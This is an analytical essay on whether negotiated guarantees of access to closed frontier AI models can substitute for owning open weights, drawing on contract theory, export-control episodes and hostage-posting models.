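# Revocable access to closed frontier AI models: can a guarantee of access replace owning the weights?

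## How access to a closed model works and who can end it

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models closed, which means they keep the weights to themselves and sell use of the models as a service. Others, including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have released prominent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Most users of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, use closed ones. They depend on a provider, the company that serves the model, which may be the developer or a cloud firm reselling it.

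For most countries the provider is foreign. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Three episodes have shown customers that they can lose access. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China and other countries it does not support (Caixin, *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries*, 2024). In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models anywhere in the world (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

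### One request, there and back

A bank might use Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort customer complaints. Its software reaches Claude through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to a model on someone else's servers. The bank opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that ties each request to that account. When a complaint arrives, the software sends Anthropic the key, the name of the model, a maximum length for the answer, and the complaint with some instructions. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each key belongs to one organisation, and each organisation has limits on its monthly spending and requests per minute.

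The model then runs on hardware outside the bank, and the bank receives the generated text with a count of input and output tokens (roughly, word fragments). In the smallest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the greeting "Hello, Claude" counts as 12 tokens and the reply "Hello!" as 6. The weights stay on that hardware throughout, so the provider only has to stop responding to the bank's requests to end its access.

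By default, Anthropic's servers do not keep a conversation between requests, so the bank's software sends the whole history each time. (A newer option lets the servers hold the conversation until five minutes after the last request.) Because the bank has the full record of its requests and the model's answers, it can send that record to a different model in a cut-off, the withdrawal of access from a customer, a country or everyone, though it can get no further answers from the old model.

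### What the customer still holds

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer keeps all rights to its inputs and owns the outputs. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 does the same, and adds that the customer gets "only a limited right to use the Services". If the service stops, the customer still has its prompts, the outputs it has already received and its own code, but it has no copy of the model.

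Providers also hold some things that customers think of as their own. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. The fine-tuned version runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI shuts it down on the same schedule as the base model. OpenAI also stored reusable prompts for customers, but it set 30 November 2026 as the end of that feature and told customers to move the text into their own code. When a contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within thirty days unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise, so a customer that kept no copies may lose even its inputs.

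The customer also cannot freely train a substitute model on the answers it has saved. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing models, and OpenAI forbids using outputs to train them, with some exceptions. How much this matters depends on what counts as competing, but the terms limit the customer's most obvious way to build a model of its own from the answers it owns.

### A copy that nobody can recall

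By contrast, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), as an open-weight release in July 2026. A bank that downloads those weights and has the machines to run them sends its complaints to its own data centre. Its requests never pass through Moonshot's servers, so neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can refuse them. Woodward and Rogoyski call open models a hedge "that no producer government can switch off".

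Holding a model's weights secures access to that model but not much else. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, or Beijing could require it to. The holder also needs chips, power and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also note reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. They advise states to keep copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open.

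The same permanence protects people who want to use the model for harm. Anyone with the weights can train the safeguards out, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after releasing them cannot take the model back. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, and on the day the order arrived, Anthropic announced that it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The levels at which access can end

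Providers can cut access narrowly or broadly. In rough order of breadth, they can act on:

- An account. Anthropic may end a contract for convenience with 30 days' notice. It may suspend service at once if a customer breaks the rules, if the law forbids the service, if there is an attack on its systems, if serving the customer becomes materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts Anthropic off. It accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.
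- A region. In the help page OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, the company warns that people who opened accounts in a supported country may have trouble logging in from an unsupported one. A rule of this kind can also lie dormant: BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the block on China as the enforcement of an existing policy.
- The ownership of the customer. Anthropic's rule of 2025 covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A subsidiary in a supported country falls under it even if all its staff and servers are there.
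- A model version. Developers retire old models to free capacity for new ones, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews.
- A whole model, for everyone. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed available and its two newest did not.

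Retirement is the most common of these and probably the least alarming, since it usually moves customers to something newer, but it can still come quickly. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, about fourteen months after the date in the model's name. A bank that had tested its complaint sorter on that version had two months to test it on another. The June 2026 withdrawal instead removed the strongest models and left customers with weaker ones as their fallback, the model a user can turn to after a cut-off.

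A state worried about losing access in a political crisis cannot rely on the notice periods, because their exceptions cover the situations it fears. OpenAI's six months' notice applies "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Anthropic may end a contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service.

Ending access does not destroy the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make them available again one day. Access can therefore be restored, which optimists about guarantees will count in their favour, but the provider decides both when to end access and whether to restore it.

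### Who can end it

The developer has the most direct power to end access, since it holds the weights and writes the contract. A cloud firm that resells the model can also end access for its own customers. Amazon, for its Bedrock service, and Google, for its managed version of Claude, set their own retirement dates, which may fall earlier or later than Anthropic's. The data company Databricks, another reseller, listed Claude Sonnet 4 for retirement on 9 October 2026, almost four months after Anthropic retired it on its own API.

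Buying through a reseller may spread the risk of ordinary retirements a little, but it did not help in June 2026. Customers who used the two models through the large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the supplier of the model and not on the platforms. These customers may also have waited longer to get the models back. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave 1 July as the date for its own products but promised the return on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only "as quickly as possible".

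The provider's home government can also end access, because it can legally order the company to cut customers off. The order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Governments can also intervene before customers get access to a model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. China has comparable powers over its own developers.

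The customer's own government can also cut off access, though discussions of access often leave this out. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, the Chinese authorities had blocked the ChatGPT app long before OpenAI acted against China, and Chinese developers used the API to get around the block until OpenAI closed that route in 2024. No promise from a foreign company or a foreign state helps a user against a block by their own government.

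Any one of several parties can end access. A promise from one does not bind the others, and a company's promise provides little assurance if its home government can overrule it.

### What a guarantee would have to replace

An access guarantee is a promise by a provider or its home government that a customer or state will keep access to closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated guarantees first in their proposed strategy for states without a frontier developer, ahead of open-weight models as a hedge. Standard contracts provide much less assurance. Anthropic, for example, expressly declines to warrant that use of its services will be uninterrupted.

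Guarantees of access affect the case for open release because fear of a cut-off is one reason to want open weights. A government that expects to lose a foreign service has reason to fund an open-weight developer, or at least to oppose limits on publishing weights. Some developers and states, called holdouts here, could release models close to the frontier or back such a release, and anyone who thinks this too dangerous would have to persuade them not to. If a guarantee gave holdouts the security that weights give, fear of a cut-off would no longer be a reason for them to publish.

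A user who accepts a promise of access instead of the weights gives up security, though. Published weights don't depend on anyone's continued goodwill, because the developer cannot undo the publication even if it or its government changes its mind. A promise of access can fail at any time, leaving the user without a model unless it arranged for a fallback beforehand. The exchange therefore makes sense only if the promise is a credible commitment, which the user can believe because the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or because something has made breaking it impossible.

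Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) suggests that many governments face a choice between forms of managed dependence, since few can build their own frontier models. It therefore matters whether anyone can promise continued access to a closed model credibly enough that states and developers would accept the promise in place of the weights.

Some people argue that only owning the weights makes access secure, because whoever controls the servers, or can give orders to those who do, can still cut it off. Others argue that access can be guaranteed well enough. They point to the revenue that providers would lose by cutting it off, to contracts and law, and to local deployment, which means running a closed model on hardware that the customer or its state controls. They add that a user with a decent fallback does not need certainty. Still others oppose such a guarantee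 because they see the power to withdraw a dangerous model, or to shut out a dangerous user, as a large part of the reason to keep models closed, and a guarantee strong enough to replace the weights would give that power away.

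## The case that only weights in one's own hands are secure

After the shutdown of June 2026, politicians who agree on little else called for their countries to have their own AI. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds) reports some of the reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug any infrastructure whose models and computing power a country does not control. Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, said that nations without their own models would increasingly depend on the choices of other powers. Geert Wilders, who leads the Dutch far right, wanted Fable 5 back and faster work on the Netherlands' own models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access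 that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

### What the advocates of ownership want

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the shutdown, makes the case at more length. The Council sees the order as the arrival of a "kill switch", meaning the remote suspension of a digital service, and says smaller cases foreshadowed it. It cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost American digital services under US sanctions. The Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of office software or cloud hosting is unlikely. It worries more about AI because it reads the order as a sign that Washington now classes the best models as strategic assets. It wants Europe to have its own computing power and frontier research,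 and public procurement that favours European suppliers. It thinks data centres on French soil would not be enough, because the United States could still cut off American services that run in them.

The politicians whom Rennolds quotes want domestic companies, and none of them mentions open weights. A French ministry that rents a model from Mistral, the Paris developer that Bardella wants France to support, does not hold the weights. It still depends on a provider, though one that answers to French law.

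*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), written in March, before the shutdown, is the clearest source for the claim that a state needs the weights themselves. Grogan's main case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, which depended on it as a customer. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed every lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems. A day later OpenAI announced an agreement with limits that Grogan considers substantively identical to Anthropic's. Grogan concludes that the government objected to a supplier's freedom to change or withdraw the service, whatever its current rules were, and that "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms".

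That reading of the government's motives is open to doubt, because OpenAI also keeps control of its closed models and the government signed anyway. Grogan replies that OpenAI had released two open-weight models in August 2025, which agencies can run on isolated networks without dealing with the company. But the episode does show that a government can end up arguing with a provider about what the government may do, even when it has more legal power over that provider than any foreign customer will ever have.

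Some model builders think that even owning the weights is not enough. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set out to build "fully open and sovereign" models at the University of Waterloo in Canada. A model qualifies only if all the data and training code behind it, including those behind any earlier model it was built from, are public and free of proprietary parts. A model fine-tuned from downloaded weights fails this test if the original developer kept the training data secret, which leaves the holder able to run the model indefinitely but unable to rebuild it.

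Lin and colleagues have so far built only a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. They trained it from scratch on a handful of graphics processors, and they report that it competes with rerankers built on other people's open weights. They do not aim to match the frontier laboratories, and they expect their early search systems to be hybrids, in which a closed frontier model might direct the work while sovereign components do the searching.

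### Who decides when the contract is silent

Economists have a well-developed account of why negotiating a better contract may not secure a customer's access. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the fact that no contract can cover every event. A contract grants specific rights, and the owner of the asset keeps all the others, which they call residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the contract has no clause about a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one.

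Suppose a ministry builds its benefits system on one closed model. Its contract may fix the price, the usage limits and where the provider stores data, but not what happens if a new version of the model reads claims differently, or if the ministry wants to use it for fraud investigations that the provider's rules neither clearly allow nor forbid. The provider decides in these cases because it owns the weights. Standard terms make this worse for the customer by leaving many of the gaps to the provider's discretion.

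The same theory explains how a supplier can exploit a customer who has come to depend on it. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal because the plant would otherwise have to haul coal from far away. Economists call this hold-up. Grossman and Hart credit Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), along with Oliver Williamson, with tracing the problem to investments that are worth less outside the relationship than inside it.

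In the formal model, two firms sign a contract at date 0, and their managers then make investments, *a*₁ and *a*₂, that suit the relationship. At date 1 the owner of each firm's assets chooses how to use them, *q*₁ and *q*₂. Manager *i* receives a benefit *B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)], which depends on that manager's own investment and on both firms' choices. No contract can settle the *q*'s in advance, but the model assumes that the two sides bargain at date 1 and reach an efficient deal, so the assets are used efficiently. The waste is in the earlier investments, because a manager who expects the other side to take a share of the gains invests too little.

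Suppose the ministry can spend €10 million on adapting its systems to one model, which saves it €16 million if it can keep using that model and nothing if it can't. Once the ministry has spent the money, the provider can ask for a new price. If they split the €16 million evenly, the ministry gets back only €8 million of the €10 million it spent. A ministry that expects this will not build the system, and so gives up a project worth €6 million. With the weights on its own machines, it would keep the whole €16 million, less the cost of running them.

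Providers may well have reason to raise prices. The French AI and Digital Council notes that they have subsidised access heavily so far, and expects this to change as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells the alternative, but his list fairly describes residual control.

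A provider can extract more money from a customer who cannot easily leave. If the ministry could move to an equally good model for €1 million, the provider could not extract much more than that. Grogan writes that a customer can replace an API endpoint, the address to which its software sends requests, "in an afternoon". This is probably too optimistic for a ministry that must retest a benefits system before trusting it again. It also conflicts with Grogan's own conclusion, because a government that could switch so easily would have little to fear from any one supplier and less need to own weights. Hart points out that the power plant can protect itself without buying the mine, by locating equally far from several mines and paying more for transport. Lawfare published a similar proposal that governments practise switching between model providers until they can do it in a crisis.

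Ownership also has drawbacks in this theory. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try new ideas and may lose part of the reward, so the manager has less reason to look for them. A developer that had to hand over its weights would likewise have less reason to train the next model. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody else can run it, since the manager can then demand a huge raise. This limit matters a good deal for AI, where the scarce resource is often the team that can produce the next model. A ministry that owns this year's weights has no control over that team.

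According to VoxEU, Hart himself turned away from residual rights because of an objection to the theory by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argue, roughly, that parties who can foresee how much they would lose from an event can write a contract that works as well as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the event. Such contracts are elaborate and need a court that can enforce them, so they offer limited protection to a ministry whose supplier is under a foreign government's orders.

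### When a state controls the supplier

After June, Europeans most feared a cut-off ordered by a government. Hold-up does not describe this well, because the coal mine threatens to supply bad coal to get more money, while a provider under a government order cannot sell access at any price. The customer therefore has nothing to negotiate, and having several suppliers does not help if they must all obey the same government.

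In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. Most of those hubs are in a few rich countries. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. The United States obtained data from SWIFT after the September 2001 attacks, and American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

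A provider of closed models is a hub in both respects, because its customers' requests pass through its servers and its home government can order it to refuse them. The French AI and Digital Council takes this view of the June order. It sees the order as an extension of Washington's containment of China, which had until then relied mainly on controls on Nvidia's chips.

The comparison with SWIFT strengthens the case for owning weights. SWIFT is useful to a bank because other banks are on it, so a private copy of its software would be worthless. A model works just as well for a user who is cut off from everyone else. A state with a copy of the weights can therefore keep using the model after being cut off, which Iranian banks could not do with SWIFT, and it doesn't have to send its requests to a foreign provider. It may still depend on foreign chips, but the chips it already has keep working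 after an embargo, giving it years to adjust that an API customer would not have.

### What people who run their own models say they gain

Most of the argument so far concerns what could happen, but Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied people who had already chosen to run models themselves. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, dated March 2023 to January 2025, from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who use open models on their own hardware. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, of which the researchers kept 23. They took the most-discussed posts from these topics and removed those that did not fit, leaving 134, of which 55 concerned openness and the choice to use open models. One researcher coded the material, and the team met regularly to discuss the coding. The paper gives its sample size inconsistently, as 134 posts with 2,270 comments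 in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another.

Members described gains in reliability. One said that unannounced changes to a provider's API had broken their workflows, an everyday exercise of residual control that involved no government. Others valued privacy, including one who used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' data on site. Members also liked being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. Many also wanted models without safety filters, though others regard the lack of filters as the main danger of open weights.

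The same people complained that open models were hard to install and generally less capable, especially in languages other than English. Another member calculated that a home computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. Some members still found closed models cheaper for heavy workloads.

This is decent evidence that some users value control enough to put up with inconvenience for it. It doesn't show how common such users are, because people who tried local models and gave up, or never wanted them, have little reason to post there. The researchers also picked the most-discussed posts, which favoured topics that people like to argue about. Members reported their reasons, but nobody measured whether their systems failed less often. Hobbyists and small developers also lose much less from an outage than a ministry does, though a ministry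 has to answer for the mistakes of a weaker model. The posts end in January 2025, before the cut-offs of that September and of 2026.

### Whether control is worth a weaker model

The theory and the forum both support the claim that control has value. Advocates of ownership must also show that this value outweighs the loss in capability, because the model a state can own is usually weaker than the one it can rent. Suppose a ministry gets €10 million a year more out of a closed model than out of the best model it could hold, and a cut-off would cost it €50 million. On average, it does better by owning only if it expects cut-offs more often than once in five years. A government may reasonably refuse to rely on averages for hospitals or power grids, and the risk of hold-up somewhat strengthens the case for owning. But whether owning is better depends on figures like these, which advocates seldom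 provide.

They also disagree with their critics about how large the gap is. Grogan, writing before Fable 5 came out, holds that open models have already reached the frontier, in which case owners would give up little capability. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* describes Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, as painful to use after Fable, even for tasks it had once handled well. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a model can lose much of its value to a user when a better one appears, even though its weights have not changed. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if Europe trails by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not be worth the cost. Wachter would prefer smaller, more efficient models.

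Building its own model costs a state much more. An essay from the Brussels university VUB accepts that one order from Washington can cut off Europe's access, but still calls a competitive European model impossible, chiefly because the best models help to improve themselves. Silicon Continent points out that Meta will spend more on chips this year than Germany spends on defence, and is still failing to catch up. Mistral is Europe's best hope, but *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) says it trails the frontier and relies on American technology. A state that only downloads weights avoids nearly all of this expense, but it is limited to what foreign developers choose to publish.

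Renting can require concessions as well as fees, however. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to proposals that Europe should offer American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives in return for access to the best models. Caffarra complains that those making the proposals seem willing to give up almost anything. If access comes with such concessions, they count against renting, as does the risk of a cut-off.

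A state can also rent the best model for daily work and keep open weights as a fallback. This works well for the benefits system, where last year's model can probably still read a claim. The French AI and Digital Council singles out the loss of Mythos and other advanced models for cybersecurity. A fallback works much less well there, because a defender with an older model may face attackers with newer ones.

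## The case that access can be guaranteed well enough

The weights a state can download are older than the strongest models, so a state that wants the strongest models for cyber defence has to rely on someone's promise of access. People who defend such promises mostly concede that a promise can fail. They argue that a state can live with a small risk of being cut off, as it does when it buys gas from a foreign supplier, and that rules or bargaining power can keep the risk small. They disagree about who should make the promise and what would make the promiser keep it.

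### Rules, exemptions and leverage

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other, as they do for energy and defence supplies. The producing state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before acting, exempt them from the restrictions, and offer remedies. The United States has begun to promote exports of chips, cloud services and models as packages, and Woodward and Rogoyski want those deals to include enforceable continuity terms. They do not expect the assurances to hold every time, so they also want states to practise switching to their stored open weights.

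Only Washington can limit its own orders to cut off access, so *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) proposes rules for it to adopt. Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google and Microsoft, does not expect Washington to promise never to order a cut-off. Under the proposed rules, it would cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally give notice, name the law it was using and let the partner fix the problem first. It would try milder steps, such as slowing the service, before a full cut-off, and the systems behind essential public services would keep running even then. Chavez would test these terms in US export deals and later have Congress put them into law.

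These rules leave Washington considerable discretion. They protect only partners that keep security commitments, and they focus on systems whose failure would harm the public, so a company that uses Claude to write marketing copy would gain little. The list of reasons ends with "similar damaging actions", which a determined official could interpret broadly. Most of the reasons concern a partner's misconduct, whereas the June 2026 order arose from a reported flaw in Fable 5 itself. In such cases, Chavez asks the government to justify the breadth of a restriction and choose the narrowest one that meets the concern. Washington could still have withdrawn the model, but it would have had to explain why allied agencies could not keep it.

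AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary by Afek Shamir, relies more on interests than on rules. Shamir wants Europe to deter a cutoff by hosting the computing power that American developers lack and by acting together with the other countries on which those developers depend. A week after the order, Shamir predicted that access would return, because the order also covered foreign staff inside American laboratories and so obstructed work on the next models. Access returned on 1 July.

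Governments have already tried exempting allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework giving eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips and model weights. The framework put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. The Trump administration rescinded it four months later, before its main obligations took effect. After the June 2026 order, G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. On 26 June Washington exempted some partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

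None of this amounts to the published criteria that Woodward and Rogoyski ask for. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the US government previews new models before any trusted partner does, and that a classified threshold determines which models this covers. The partner programme is in some confusion, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests. Even after Washington lifted the controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports.

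### How a promise becomes believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains that a corporation's legal right to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, since few people would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay. A promise needs this kind of backing whenever the promiser might later gain by breaking it. Schelling's extreme example is a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain from a promise of silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe one unless the prisoner confesses to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail.

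*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) models the problem as a small game, which can be applied to AI access with invented numbers. Suppose a state gains 10 if it builds its services on a closed model and keeps access, but loses 20 if the provider later cuts it off. The provider gains 10 by serving the state and 15 by cutting it off. If the state never signs up, both get nothing. The state foresees that the provider would do better by cutting it off, so it doesn't sign up, and both miss the 10 they could have gained.

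The provider could first put up a "hostage", something it values at *K* and loses if it cuts access. Breaking the promise would then bring it 15 − *K*, so it keeps the promise as long as *K* is more than 5. In general, the promise holds if *K* > *T* − *R*, where *T* is the provider's payoff from breaking it, before subtracting *K*, and *R* is its payoff from keeping it. The provider is willing to put up the hostage because there would be no deal without it.

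A hostage can be a contractual penalty, a deposit or a data centre on the customer's territory. Friedman points out in *The Hostage Problem* that the best hostage is valuable to the giver and useless to the holder, because a holder who could profit from keeping it has a reason to make the deal fail. A data centre is an imperfect hostage because the host state could use it.

Friedman also describes a case in which giving a hostage failed to secure a promise. During England's twelfth-century civil war, the baron John Marshal gave King Stephen his son as security for a promise to surrender Newbury Castle. Marshal then prepared the castle for a siege and said he could have more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much Marshal valued the boy, and could not bring himself to kill him. A penalty for cutting off access can likewise fail because the provider cares less about it than the customer thinks,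 or because the customer is unwilling to impose it.

As the previous section described, a ministry that adapts its systems to one model becomes easy to exploit. But Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, argues that such irreversible, specialised investments can also serve as hostages when both sides make them, because each side then has something to lose if the relationship ends. A developer that built data centres specifically for European governments would be in a position somewhat like the ministry's.

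A party may also keep a promise because it wants future business. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side expects later deals to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. Parties who distrust each other can give themselves later deals to protect by splitting one large exchange into many small ones. In Schelling's example, two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. A state could likewise rent a model for a few minor systems and rely on it more as the provider builds a record of keeping its promises. But a good record in quiet years is weak evidence of what the provider would do in a crisis, and Raub warns that the prospect of future sanctions is not enough when someone has a "golden opportunity" to cheat.

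Other customers would also notice if the United States broke a promise of access. Chavez notes that US officials have called their promise of American chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", and argues that breaking such a public promise without a compelling reason would do Washington some harm. The harm would probably be smaller after a change of government, because a president may feel little embarrassment about breaking a predecessor's word. Chavez acknowledges that President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office.

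Courts are the most familiar way to enforce a promise, though Williamson (1985) argues in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that trading partners govern their contracts mainly through their own arrangements. A court can hold a provider to its contract when the provider's only reason to break it is profit. Unless a statute limits what the government may order, a court offers much less protection against a sanctions order, which Chavez says overrides any conflicting contract.

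### When breaking the promise pays

All these devices work by increasing what a provider loses if it breaks its promise. Let *G* be what the provider would gain in a given year by cutting off a country, and *L* what it would lose, including revenue, damages, any hostage and the trust of other customers. The provider cuts access when *G* > *L*. Since *G* varies from year to year, the yearly chance of a cut-off is the probability that *G* exceeds *L*.

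Suppose that in 80 years out of 100 the provider has nothing to gain from cutting off access. In 15 years a shortage of chips makes it worth $1 billion to move capacity to customers who pay more. In 3 years political pressure at home makes a cut-off worth $5 billion. In the remaining 2 years a security crisis makes a cut-off worth $100 billion. For example, the model might turn out to be dangerous, and the provider might face prosecution if it kept serving foreigners.

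| Loss from breaking the promise (*L*) | Chance of a cut-off in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 20% | 89% |
| $2 billion | 5% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 18% |
| $50 billion | 2% | 18% |

The first few billion dollars of penalty make a large difference because they remove the ordinary commercial temptation to break the promise. Raising the penalty above $5 billion achieves nothing more until it passes $100 billion, which no provider is likely to offer. Raub observes that real hostages (assets pledged to back a promise) tend to be of limited value, and adds uncertainty to the model partly because things can go wrong even when nobody has cheated.

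Whether a 2% annual risk of a cut-off is low enough depends on what the customer stands to lose. The ministry in the previous section gained €10 million a year by renting and would lose €50 million in a cut-off, so it would break even at a risk of 20% a year. A 5% risk costs it an average of €2.5 million a year and a 2% risk only €1 million, so it does much better by renting in either case. This is the best argument for an imperfect guarantee, and it holds even if the provider might not always keep its word.

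The argument is weaker for cyber defence. The remaining 2% yearly chance of a cut-off comes entirely from security crises, when a defender may need the model most. If losing it then cost €600 million, that risk would cost an average of €12 million a year, and the ministry would do better with its own weights, provided they were capable enough. Woodward and Rogoyski's fallback helps here because it reduces the damage from a cut-off, whereas the guarantee only makes one less likely.

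Consultation could also help by correcting the decision-maker's estimate of *G*. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, a law professor's account of the June order, describes a process that reportedly came down to a ninety-minute ultimatum, with no notice to allies. According to press reports it cites, some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If that is right, Washington overestimated what it would gain by withdrawing the models, and a day of technical discussion might have changed the decision. If consultation exposed half of all such alarms as mistaken, the 2% would fall to 1% without any increase in the penalty. But officials who believe an attack is hours away will not wait for allies to comment, and Chavez's rules include a faster track for emergencies.

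### Whether a government counts its companies' losses

A provider that chooses to cut off customers bears the loss itself, but when a government orders the cut-off, much of the loss falls on that country's companies. Sceptics reply that the executive branch may ignore those losses, in which case the revenue a provider stands to lose does not protect its customers.

The chance of a cut-off depends on how much weight the government gives its companies' losses. With that weight included, the government cuts access when *G* > *S* + *wF*, where *S* is the government's own loss, *F* is its companies' loss, and *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose that *F* is $10 billion, *S* is $0.5 billion, and the government faces the same possible gains as the provider in the table. The yearly chance of a cut-off is then 2% if the government counts its companies' losses in full. If it ignores them, the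 chance is 20%, however much the companies earn abroad.

The sceptics have some evidence that *w* can be low. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive that designation. Christakis argues that the June order was not aimed at Europe, partly because the government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. This is more reassuring about Washington's attitude to its allies than about the guarantee, since a government willing to take a product away from its own citizens was evidently not much deterred by the developer's lost sales. Woodward and Rogoyski see foreign revenue as a reason not to cut access, but they accept that the order overrode it.

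Still, *w* is probably not zero. Shamir points out that Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China because China was an important market for the company. Defenders of guarantees can also accept a low *w* and try to raise *S* by making sure a cut-off damages things the government itself wants. The June order did some damage of this kind when it locked foreign employees out of Anthropic's own models and took a defensive tool away from Americans who protect critical systems. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

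It is hard to tell how much these losses influenced the government. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, which fits Shamir's explanation. But Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards before releasing the model again, which removed much of the reason for the order. Either a high *S* or a lower *G* could explain the reversal. In any case, the pressure shortened the cut-off but did not prevent it. A shorter cut-off helps a business that can wait three weeks much more than it helps a hospital under attack.

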